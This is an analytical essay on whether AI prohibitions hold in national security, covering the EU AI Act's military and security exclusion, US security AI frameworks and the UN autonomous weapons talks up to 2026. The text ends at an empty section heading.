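# The autonomous weapons talks as a test of whether AI prohibitions hold in national security

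## What is being tested, and what would count as a pass?

Several governments prohibit particular uses of AI. The European Union, for example, bans social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them unfairly for a low score. No treaty prohibits a military use of AI. Governments have discussed one such use, autonomous weapons, at the United Nations since 2014, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years without committing to binding rules.

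Some scientists and campaigners want international bans on the most dangerous abilities that AI systems might acquire, and they cite the civilian bans as a foundation. If AI prohibitions lose their force wherever national security is at stake, that foundation is weaker than it looks, because armed forces and intelligence services have obvious reasons to want powerful systems of their own.

### The civilian bans

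The best-known civilian bans are in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). It originally banned eight uses of AI: manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive means in ways that cause them serious harm; exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability; social scoring; predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime; building face-recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping; emotion recognition at work and in schools; using biometric data to sort people into categories such as race or religion; and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the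 EU AI Act*.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more prohibitions, which apply from 2 December. One concerns realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rule if it markets a system meant for such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it by using a system for that purpose. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, states that the prohibition should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate images.

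### Autonomous weapons and the convention in Geneva

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. Official texts call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Israel's Harpy is an old example. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects the signal of an air-defence radar and then dives into the source. Nobody picks the particular radar. According to *Defence and artificial intelligence* (Clapp, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, the American MQ-9 Reaper drone uses AI to identify and track targets. But a remote crew decides whether to fire. A weapon can therefore use AI without being autonomous, and a fairly simple sensor can be enough to make a weapon autonomous.

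Sources differ somewhat on how common such weapons are. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigns for a treaty, calls them a present reality in its June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, by the news agency AP, cites activists who say drones that strike independently have been used in a few instances in conflict zones but not yet widely rolled out. The ICRC favours the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict where, for how long and against which targets armies may use the rest.

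The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The convention itself contains mostly procedure, and its prohibitions are in five separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon or hazard. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) presents this design as a way to keep up with new technology, because any party may propose a further protocol at any time. States choose which protocols to join. According to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers by March 2025, and 99 had joined the one on explosive remnants of war. A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. A Review Conference, held about every five years, can give the group a new task.

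All these bodies decide by consensus, which in CCW practice means that a decision passes only if no party objects. The rule applies both to starting negotiations on a protocol and to adopting it. Because governments are also free to stay out of protocols, one can block a text that would never have bound it.

### Bans on what a system can do

A frontier capability ban would prohibit building or running AI systems that have a specified dangerous ability, regardless of who uses them or why. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced systems of the day. An early list of such abilities appears in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Under that statement, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and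 none should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN in September 2025 whose signatories include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, gives similar examples and adds systems that nobody could shut down after losing control of them. It asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026.

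The most far-reaching proposal is a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would bar all states from creating AI that far exceeds human ability and permit some less advanced work only under international supervision. The draft cites the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for stopping a technology before it exists, although that protocol prohibits use and transfer, not development.

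Such bans differ in kind from Article 5. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay by outside contributors on the OECD's AI policy site, illustrates the difference. A rule against mass surveillance forbids people to use a system for that purpose but leaves the system capable of it. A rule on the system's behaviour would require developers to build it so that it could not conduct surveillance even if instructed to. Existing law mostly restricts use. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer, and found that prohibitions address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

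Some proposals that go by this name are less absolute than the definition. IDAIS would let a system copy itself with human approval, which an intelligence service could presumably give. The essay on the OECD site proposes that systems refuse to help any "unauthorised" user with biological weapons, which leaves open who does the authorising. How much such a ban would require of a defence ministry would depend on these qualifications.

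### The argument

The case against relying on the civilian bans can be put in five steps, of which the last is the conclusion.

1. Each AI prohibition that governments enact makes later ones easier to obtain.
2. A frontier capability ban would have to bind militaries and intelligence agencies, or it would fail in its purpose.
3. The autonomous weapons talks are the longest-running attempt to prohibit a use of AI by such bodies.
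4. In twelve years the talks have produced no binding instrument, that is, no treaty or protocol that creates legal obligations for the states that join it.
5. The civilian bans therefore lend little help to a frontier capability ban.

Three sources support Premise 1. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists the EU's bans among the precedents on which a global framework should build. The essay on the OECD site treats the same bans as foundations, and Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* cites them as evidence of an emerging consensus. None of the three claims that the civilian bans are enough. Euronews (2025) reported that the Global Call's signatories welcomed the EU law but thought a patchwork of national and European rules too weak for a technology that crosses borders.

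These texts are less clear about how a precedent would help. Part of the answer is the Brussels Effect, the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt EU rules because they want to sell in the EU. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, European policymakers counted on this effect when they designed the AI Act as a global blueprint, though the paper itself finds the Act's coverage of malicious uses too patchy for a good model. Because the effect works through trade, it gives a foreign defence ministry, which has nothing to sell to European consumers, no reason to change what it builds for itself. If precedent influences security bodies at all, it must do so through persuasion or by supplying tested wording.

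Premise 2 follows from the difference between uses and abilities. A ban on social scoring that exempts the army still protects people from being scored by their welfare office. But if a ban on systems that can replicate out of human control exempts the army, such a system can still exist, and its existence is the danger. The draft treaty on superintelligence therefore places obligations on states as well as on the companies within them. The premise is weaker for abilities that are dangerous mainly in the wrong hands. A rule that kept help with weapons design from the public would do some good even if a few state laboratories kept access.

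Premises 3 and 4 are matters of record, though the talks are the longest attempt and not the only one. In 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions on nuclear weapons, and the red-lines campaign cites this as proof that rivals can draw such lines. The agreement is a political statement with no treaty to back it. But it covers one of the most sensitive security matters, and the two sides reached it without a decade of talks.

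The weak point is the step to 5. A failed negotiation shows that the civilian bans did not help enough, but they may still have helped somewhat, and they might help a different ban in a different forum. The conclusion follows only if the weapons talks were a fair trial, in which a useful precedent would have made a visible difference.

Writers disagree about whether international prohibitions on AI can hold in national security. Anton Leicht, a critic of current AI governance strategy whose view Schwab and colleagues summarise, argues that international instruments cannot bind a US government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative, so the useful work lies in governing how models are deployed. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) uses the weapons talks to illustrate the difficulty of agreeing on red lines, but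 reaches a more hopeful conclusion. States remain widely divided after years of talks, but they agreed on a set of high-level principles in 2019, and the paper concludes that a community can approach red lines in small steps. The red-lines campaign lists autonomous weapons among the prohibitions that could command broad international consensus, though years of talks have not yet produced that consensus.

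### Three ways a ban could cross into security

"Precedent" is too vague to test because a civilian prohibition could influence the security field in three ways. It could apply to security uses directly, security rules could adopt its content, or people could cite it as an argument. Each requires different evidence.

Scope means that the law itself covers security bodies. Evidence of this would be an article that extends the ban to armed forces or intelligence services, or a court ruling or fine against one of them. The AI Act excludes military use, as Clapp notes, so any success on scope would have to come from related areas, such as policing or systems with both civilian and military users. Article 5 does restrict live face recognition by police, which shows that a ban can bind some armed state bodies.

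Content means that a text on security adopts a similar ban. The test is to compare the civilian rules with the texts from the Geneva talks, above all the set of elements, a non-binding text that the expert group adopted in September 2026. Similarity alone proves little. The AI Act calls its banned category "unacceptable risk", and the ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that pose an "unacceptable risk" of violating international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, but both could have taken the phrase from the ordinary vocabulary of risk regulation. Better evidence would be a provision that prohibits the same conduct and entered the Geneva drafts after the EU had settled its own wording, or a working paper that traces a Geneva provision to the EU rules.

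A state uses the civilian ban as an argument when it cites that ban as a reason to accept a military one. Clapp reports that some experts expect something similar, with the AI Act shaping the debate on military AI even though the Act excludes it. Evidence would appear in statements and proposals in the talks, and its strength would depend on who made them. The European Parliament already wants lethal autonomous weapons prohibited, so a European delegation that invoked the AI Act would show that the precedent is available, but not that it had changed anyone's mind. It would be much stronger evidence if a government that had resisted binding rules changed its position and gave the civilian bans as its reason.

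These don't count equally towards a pass. Success on scope would be the most valuable in practice, because the obligation would apply at once, without new negotiation. The best evidence for the campaigners' claim that existing bans ease the way to new ones would be success on both content and argument, with states adopting a binding rule on a security use of AI and saying on record that the civilian bans helped them accept it. A similar rule that nobody connected to the civilian bans would show that prohibitions can survive in the security field, but it would leave premise 1 unsupported. If states cited the bans but agreed to nothing binding, the precedent would have had little effect.

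Another, simpler standard comes from the talks' own supporters. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called on governments to conclude negotiations on a binding instrument by 2026, as UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. The talks have failed by that standard, but it doesn't show why they failed.

### Other reasons the talks could have failed

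One rival explanation is the forum's consensus rule, which lets any one of the 128 parties stop an agreement that nearly everyone else wants. Activists at the November conference said that most countries supported work towards a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 11 No. 4*, from a disarmament group that wants the issue moved elsewhere, describes consensus in the CCW as a veto that states have used systematically for years. The group also complains that the convention has dealt inadequately with mines and incendiary weapons. If that is right, AI is less likely to explain the convention's record, since neither weapon depends on it. If the forum is the problem, progress should be faster where states can vote or a willing group can go ahead alone, and bans on frontier AI could avoid the problem by starting there.

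Military interest is harder to separate from the argument under test. AP describes Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop AI weapons. The Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI grew from a little over $600 million in 2016 to about $1.8 billion in 2024, by the figures in Clapp, so the stakes rose during the talks. One reading is that this kind of interest is what it means for prohibitions to lose their force in national security. A narrower reading is that these governments oppose a ban because this particular weapon is useful to them. In that case, a ban on a capability that no general wants, such as a system that its own operators cannot switch off, might meet less resistance, though a ban on AI that helps with cyberattacks would probably meet just as much.

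Timing also complicates the test. The talks began ten years before the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 5 had applied for less than 22 months when the Review Conference met in November 2026. For most of their history, the talks cannot have tested the civilian bans' influence, because the EU had no such bans to cite. The ICRC also argues that prevention works best before a weapon spreads, and it now describes autonomous weapons as spreading fast. A precedent set in 2024 may have come too late for these weapons but still be early enough for abilities that no AI system yet has.

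## Do civilian AI prohibitions apply to military and security uses?

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act apply to police forces but not to armies at war or spies gathering intelligence, because Article 2(3) excludes military, defence and national security purposes from the whole law. In Europe, the civilian bans therefore mostly do not apply directly to the security field. The extent of the exclusion depends on the clause's wording, how the EU's Court of Justice interprets it, and what happens when a system built for one purpose is used for another.

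### The wording of the exclusion

Article 2(3) has three parts, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* as they stood after the July 2026 amendments. Under the first, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security. The second exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets, puts into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third exempts systems that nobody has marketed or put into service in the EU, if people there use only the output and exclusively for those purposes. An American company that analysed drone footage on its own servers and sent the results to a European army could rely on this third part.

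Under the phrase "where and in so far", the test applies to each sale or use rather than to the software itself. The Act can therefore cover a program when a coastguard uses it to catch smugglers, but not when a navy uses the same program to track warships.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion for sellers but barely limits it for military users. According to the explanatory text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a system sold both for an excluded purpose and for another one, such as policing, falls within the Act, and its provider must comply. Under the same recital, armed forces may still use such a system for military purposes, and that use stays outside the Act. Even a product sold only to civilians leaves the Act's scope when an army uses it, with or without modification.

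The Act might still restrain armies indirectly, through their suppliers. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that a company serving both civilian and military markets would need at least two versions of its product, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The second version may not be profitable. This argument is plausible for requirements such as testing or documentation, where the company can save money by meeting the civilian standard everywhere. It is less plausible for the prohibitions in Article 5, because a prohibited function has no lawful civilian version to standardise on. A company that wants to sell such a function can sell it only for the military and security uses that the Act excludes.

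The exemption in Article 2(3) applies "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so it also covers contractors. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a private operator that runs live face recognition for an intelligence agency, in which case neither the operator nor the agency has to obey the ban. But if soldiers use a military system for law enforcement, public security or humanitarian work, even temporarily, the Act applies and whoever uses the system must ensure that it complies.

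Some activities are hard to classify as military or civilian. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether "military" in an earlier draft would include peacekeeping, conflict prevention and stabilisation after a war, none of which need involve lethal force. The final recital partly answers this by listing humanitarian purposes as non-military. The Act probably covers an army's use of a surveillance drone to find flood victims, but one could argue either way about a peacekeeping patrol.

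Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act separately excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A laboratory can therefore build a system that would be illegal to sell, even without a military customer. This exclusion is tolerable in a law that regulates how AI is used, but it would defeat a ban on AI capabilities.

### Why the clause exists and who wanted it

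Recital 24 justifies the exclusion of military uses on the ground that defence policy is subject to public international law, which it calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, it cites the member states' sole responsibility under the EU treaties, along with the field's own operational needs and national rules.

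Most of these reasons concern who should make the rules. Only the appeal to operational needs suggests that a prohibition right for civilians could be wrong for a security service. Taken at face value, the recital is weak evidence that lawmakers thought AI bans unsuitable for armies. It leaves the question to member states and to international law, mainly the CCW in the case of autonomous weapons.

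The division of powers cannot explain the whole clause, though. The first part of Article 2(3) already protects national powers, and the second also exempts private firms and the systems they sell. Clapp reports that during the negotiations several member states, notably France, pushed for exemptions and minimal restrictions on AI in defence and security, to preserve Europe's strategic autonomy.

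The clause took its present form late. The Council, which represents member state governments, adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. The two reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. The Verfassungsblog article says the exclusion was adopted in the final stages of their three-way talks with the Commission. ECNL was already discussing a narrower exclusion, for military purposes, in March 2022. By the end, the dispute seems to have been more about how far the exclusion should extend, especially into national security, than about whether armies should have one.

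Governments had already tried in 2021 to put nearly the same wording into a proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications, after the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that EU law could apply when states enlisted private companies in security work. They tried again with the AI Act. This history makes the exclusion weaker evidence of a special problem with AI prohibitions. The same governments had wanted to keep EU privacy law away from their security services, and presumably would have wanted the same for any other law that affected those services.

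The European Parliament accepted the exclusion although it had called for a ban on autonomous weapons in resolutions of 2018 and 2021. As Clapp describes them, the resolutions urged the Council to prevent the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, and to seek a worldwide prohibition through the CCW. Parliament was otherwise fairly open to military AI, provided that humans stayed in command and that people and states remained legally accountable. Accepting the exclusion is compatible with wanting a weapons ban if one thinks the ban belongs in a treaty rather than in a law about the internal market. The demand for a weapons ban did not grow out of the civilian bans, since the first resolution came three years before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

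### One system, four users

Suppose a company sells camera software that claims to infer people's religion from their faces. Article 5 prohibits software that sorts individuals by biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour) to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation or sex life. The European Commission gives inferring religion from faces or tattoos as an example of a prohibited use.

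A city might want the software to find out who uses a public square. If the software labels each passer-by, both selling it and using it are illegal. The city could lawfully estimate the make-up of a crowd without categorising any individual. It could also count headscarves and crosses, because the Commission does not treat clothing and accessories as biometric data. Neither gap depends on a security purpose, so a shopping centre could use them too.

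Suppose a police force wants to run the same software on footage of a demonstration. Article 5 has an awkwardly worded exception, under which the ban does not cover labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read alone, the last phrase could permit police to do what the ban forbids everyone else to do. In its guidelines, the Commission reads the phrase more narrowly, as permission to label and filter existing datasets. Its example is a collection of suspected child abuse images, which investigators sort by age, eye colour or scars to identify victims. On that reading, the police may not use the software on the demonstrators. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the phrase means.

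The EU used its data protection powers to apply this ban to police, and Denmark has an opt-out that lets it decide not to apply such rules fully. A Danish police force might therefore be allowed to use software that would be illegal for a Swedish one.

An intelligence service wants to use the software to look for members of an extremist network that is planning attacks. The Commission's guidelines do not discuss this case, but Article 2(3) excludes national security purposes from the entire Act, so the ban should not apply, as with the live face recognition in the guidelines' example. If the service later ran the software for detectives in an ordinary fraud case, it would be doing law enforcement and the ban would apply.

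If an army uses the software at a checkpoint in a war zone, the ban again does not apply. If the government then posts the same soldiers to a railway station to help the police look for thieves, they have to switch it off.

The ban therefore depends on how a system is used, and somebody has to notice when that use changes. Besliu (2026), in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, quotes a lawyer, Emanuele Gambula, who holds that even brief civilian use of a military system triggers the Act. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi objects that checking a system at that point comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected data and trained the model. His objection applies more strongly to the Act's technical requirements than to its prohibitions. A regulator can see that a program sorts people by religion without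 its training history, but only if the regulator knows the program is running, and an army has little reason to disclose that.

### Exceptions for the police

The Act treats the police quite differently from the army. It keeps them inside the law and writes their exceptions into the prohibitions themselves.

The most detailed exceptions are to the ban on real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in publicly accessible places. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; and to locate or identify suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use must be strictly necessary, and a judge or an independent authority must normally authorise it in advance. Police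 may use the technology only if their member state has passed a law permitting it.

The ban on live face recognition has other limits. It covers only use, so companies may sell these systems to the police. It does not cover searches of recorded footage, which face lighter restrictions. It also applies only in publicly accessible spaces, which do not include border crossing points or prisons. The ban on predicting crime has an exception for systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a criminal act. The emotion recognition ban covers only workplaces and schools, so a detective may in principle use such a system on a suspect, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk AI.

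These exceptions are wide, but courts can check their conditions. A police force that wants to scan a crowd for a terrorist has to show necessity and obtain permission. An intelligence service doing the same thing for national security does not have to do either under the AI Act. The European Commission also confirms that the Act covers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency. Lawmakers were evidently able to prohibit some uses of AI by armed officers who deal with terrorism, but they entirely exempted a set of purposes that governments regard as theirs alone.

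Terrorism can be hard to classify as either a policing or a national security matter. The Court of Justice defines national security as the protection of the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, and it names terrorism as a threat to them. Article 5 of the Act also treats terrorism as a police matter. An official who wants to avoid the Act's conditions on police therefore has an incentive to describe an operation as national security.

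### Could the Court of Justice narrow the exclusion?

The case for a narrower reading rests on the Court's decisions, as the Verfassungsblog article describes them. The Court has long required a strict interpretation when governments invoke security to depart from EU law. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that the national security exception covers purely governmental activity. EU rules apply when a state obliges private companies to take part and EU law regulates the field. In *Privacy International*, decided the same day, it added that acting to protect national security does not by itself exempt a government from EU law.

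The exemption in Article 2(3) covers contractors as well as governments, so it appears to conflict with the 2020 ruling. Vogiatzoglou argues that the ruling should prevail, because the Court's interpretation of the treaties ranks above ordinary legislation. If she is right, Article 5 might still apply to a company that an intelligence agency hired to sort people by religion.

The obvious objection to Vogiatzoglou's argument is that the exclusion expressly covers private operators. To bring them under the Act, a court would have to find that the legislature had no right to leave them out, which is a bigger step than reading a vague exclusion narrowly. The Commission has not adopted Vogiatzoglou's position either. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the Commission's guidelines want the exclusions interpreted narrowly, yet the same guidelines place the intelligence agency's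 private operator outside the Act.

Someone would also have to bring a case, and the likely claimants are badly placed to do so. People whose faces an intelligence service has scanned will rarely know about it. If they find out, they must show that the purpose was something other than national security, and the evidence for that is in the agency's files. Member states have no common definition of national security. The Court distinguishes a threat to national security from an ordinary threat to public security by its gravity and by whether it is present or foreseeable. A company can hardly apply this test when it puts a product on the market. Until someone brings a case, the Commission and national authorities decide how strictly to enforce the boundary. The Future of Privacy Forum describes enforcement of Article 5 as highly scattered, with several authorities in a single country responsible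 for different bans.

Older law may protect people better in the meantime. EU data protection rules also exclude national security, but the 2020 ruling limits that exclusion, so the rules can still apply when an agency uses data that a telecom company or a police force collected. An agency that fed such data into the religion software could therefore fall outside the AI ban but still break data protection law. These rules help people inside the EU whose data passes through private companies. They do not restrain a weapon that selects its own targets on a battlefield. Even a complete victory in court over Article 5 would not do so, because none of the article's bans concerns weapons.

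### Similar limits in other international texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, included a similar exclusion in its 2024 Framework Convention on AI. Article 3 leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. The Verfassungsblog article finds this especially hard to justify, because the same organisation's European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security. To compensate, the AI convention refers to parties' existing obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An intelligence service exempt from the AI convention can therefore still be answerable for the same conduct under the older human rights treaty.

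The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI covers only systems in the "non-military domain". This exclusion is narrower than the European ones because it does not mention national security, so it does not obviously exempt a civilian intelligence agency. Governments excluded military AI even though the resolution creates no legal obligations, which suggests that they object to including it in any general AI instrument, whatever the instrument requires.

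Some people who work on military AI still want to apply lessons from civilian regulation. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments borrow from the AI Act its focus on concrete risks, its consultation of many interested groups and its investment in an oversight body. She presents these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as exchanging information, that reduce mistrust between rivals. She mainly recommends transferring the Act's method, so a government could adopt everything she proposes without accepting any of the Act's prohibitions.

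### Prohibitions written for the security field

Governments have sometimes accepted limits on AI in security work. The EU makes such limits a condition of funding, and the United States had a list of forbidden uses.

The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development. Clapp explains that, under the fund's 2021 regulation, projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons should not receive money if the weapons lack meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against people. The fund can still support early-warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. Whether a project qualifies should also depend on developments in international law, so a treaty agreed at the Geneva talks would affect what the fund can support.

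This restriction on military AI is binding EU law, but it is narrow. A member state may develop the same weapon with its own money. The phrase "strikes against individuals" seems not to cover a weapon like the Harpy, which attacks radars. "Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, so a project could qualify with an operator who has a few seconds to press a veto button. According to Besliu, no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to AI systems from the fund's projects after those projects end. A Commission spokesperson told her that the fund is an instrument for research and development and "does not go further than that".

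The condition almost certainly did not come from Article 5, because it became law three years before the AI Act. If the condition had a precedent, it was the unfinished debate on autonomous weapons. The condition's central phrase, "meaningful human control", is a term from that debate, and Parliament had been calling for such control since 2018.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a memorandum on AI in national security together with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework prohibited some risky uses and required extra safeguards for others, which it called "high-impact". The risks it addressed included those to human rights, privacy and international norms as well as to national security. DataGuidance, a legal information service, notes that the framework covered both new and existing AI that the US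 government developed, used or bought for national security purposes.

One item on the prohibited list, which closely matched the example of the four users, barred agencies from inferring a person's religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone. An American intelligence agency therefore could not use software that a European one could use without breaking the AI Act. Another item barred agencies from removing the human from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. The list did not ban autonomous weapons. For military uses in general, the framework required a responsible human chain of command and compliance with a political declaration on military AI that the United States had announced in 2023.

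The American framework appears to draw more on domestic policy and law than on Article 5, although the resemblance is striking and the EU had published the AI Act three months earlier, early enough to influence it. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the memorandum to section 4.8 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he issued before the EU had agreed on the Act's final text. The same order led to rules for civilian agencies in March 2024, and DataGuidance describes the framework as their national security counterpart. The American item also included disability and gender identity, which the EU's ban does not mention, and left out trade union membership, which it does. These categories look more like American discrimination law than a copy of Article 5.

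The civilian and security rules came from the same order, and the civilian rules came first. This is the best evidence so far that work on civilian AI rules can help produce prohibitions for security agencies. One government made both sets of rules. Its president could instruct both kinds of agency, and it needed no agreement from a rival power.

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which instructs the security agencies to make the most advanced AI models broadly available to their staff "without delay". According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the US privacy group EPIC, the directive rescinds and replaces the 2024 memorandum and has no comparable framework of prohibited uses. Because the White House had issued the earlier framework as part of the 2024 memorandum, the framework's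 list of prohibited uses has lost its basis, even if nobody revoked it separately. The legal news service Mondaq reports that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to write a joint strategy on AI risk, which put the deadline in October at the latest. The strategy was meant to set baseline security practices rather than forbid particular uses.

The order of events does not fit well with the view that prohibitions on AI give way when security is at stake. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, the common source of the civilian and security rules, in January 2025, within hours of taking office. The national security memorandum stayed in place for about seventeen months longer. Trump disliked most of his predecessor's AI policy, and the limits on AI in security work were among the last parts of it he removed. The Defence Fund's condition would be harder to remove, because that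 would take a new EU law and the agreement of a Parliament that has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2018.

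## What have the Geneva talks produced since 2014?

At the Geneva talks, governments agreed on eleven general principles in 2019 and on the non-binding set of elements in September 2026. They have changed the diplomats' instructions, called mandates, every few years, but have never told them to negotiate a treaty. If the changes show slow movement towards a rule, the talks are weaker evidence that AI prohibitions fail in the security field than twelve years of the same refusal would be.

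### The mandates from 2013 to 2023

The CCW's parties took up the subject in November 2013, when they decided to hold a four-day informal meeting the following May to "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of lethal autonomous weapons. They held two more, in 2015 and 2016. Experts gave talks on robotics, law and ethics, and governments responded. Because the meetings were informal, they could not adopt rules and could at most produce advice on whether to continue the talks.

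In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the expert group. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on the parties' annual meeting, the group had to follow recommendations that governments had already agreed on, which asked it to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The group could therefore only recommend options, which is far from making a rule.

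The group's first substantial result was a set of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. *Машинальный ответ*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that under one principle humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Other principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies in full and that states should review the legality of new weapons. None of the eleven prohibits a weapon, and a government could probably accept them all without cancelling any programme. For the next two years, the parties asked the group to work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", a phrase that suited both governments that wanted new law and those that preferred to discuss military practice.

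At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, supporters of a treaty tried to turn the discussions into negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries that had called for new international law by then. China was one of them, but it wanted to restrict only the use of autonomous weapons, which would have left states free to develop them. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support, and Portugal suggested a compendium of how existing law applied. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations. The conference instead asked the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" during ten days of meetings in 2022, if there was money for them.

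The next important change came in November 2023, when the parties asked the group to "formulate by consensus a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature". For the first time, the group had to write down what rules on autonomous weapons might contain. An instrument can be anything from a binding protocol to a political declaration, so supporters of a treaty could draft what they hoped would become its articles, and opponents could help without accepting that the result would bind anyone.

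The parties took this decision about three weeks before EU lawmakers reached their deal on the AI Act, so the finished law cannot have caused the change.

### Pressure from outside the expert group

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. The next month, the UN General Assembly began holding annual votes on the subject. Its resolutions do not bind states, but they pass by majority, so no single government can block one. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes before the full Assembly.

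| First Committee vote | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | Informal consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | Completion of the set of elements | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
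| October 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument | 163 | – | – | – |

The last row relies on a statement by the ICRC, which the Turkish outlet Anews quotes and which mentions only the votes in favour.

The number of supporters changed little, but the resolutions they voted for went progressively further. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions. The resolution the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2025 urged the CCW's parties to finish the set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". According to the ICRC, the 2026 resolution called for the negotiations themselves, and it received seven more votes in committee than its predecessor.

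The United States went the other way, voting for the 2023 resolution under President Biden and against the 2025 one under President Trump. A single election changed the group of opponents more than several years of argument in Geneva had. The Trump administration later also ended the American list of forbidden AI uses in national security.

A government risks little by voting in New York, because the Assembly cannot oblige it to follow up. Declaring in the CCW that it is ready to negotiate from a particular draft is a somewhat stronger commitment. In September 2025, 42 states did so in a joint statement that asked the expert group to begin negotiations on the basis of its rolling text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to a briefing from the same coalition (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Of these, 66 were parties to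 the CCW, just over half of the convention's 128 members.

Press reports from the November conference give a larger figure of around 100 countries in favour of binding rules. The numbers measure different things, since a government can want a treaty in principle without accepting the rolling text as its basis, or vote for negotiations without deciding whether the result should bind it. About 60 of the 163 states that voted for the latest resolution had presumably not decided whether the result should bind them, or had at least not declared support for binding rules.

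### The text of September 2026

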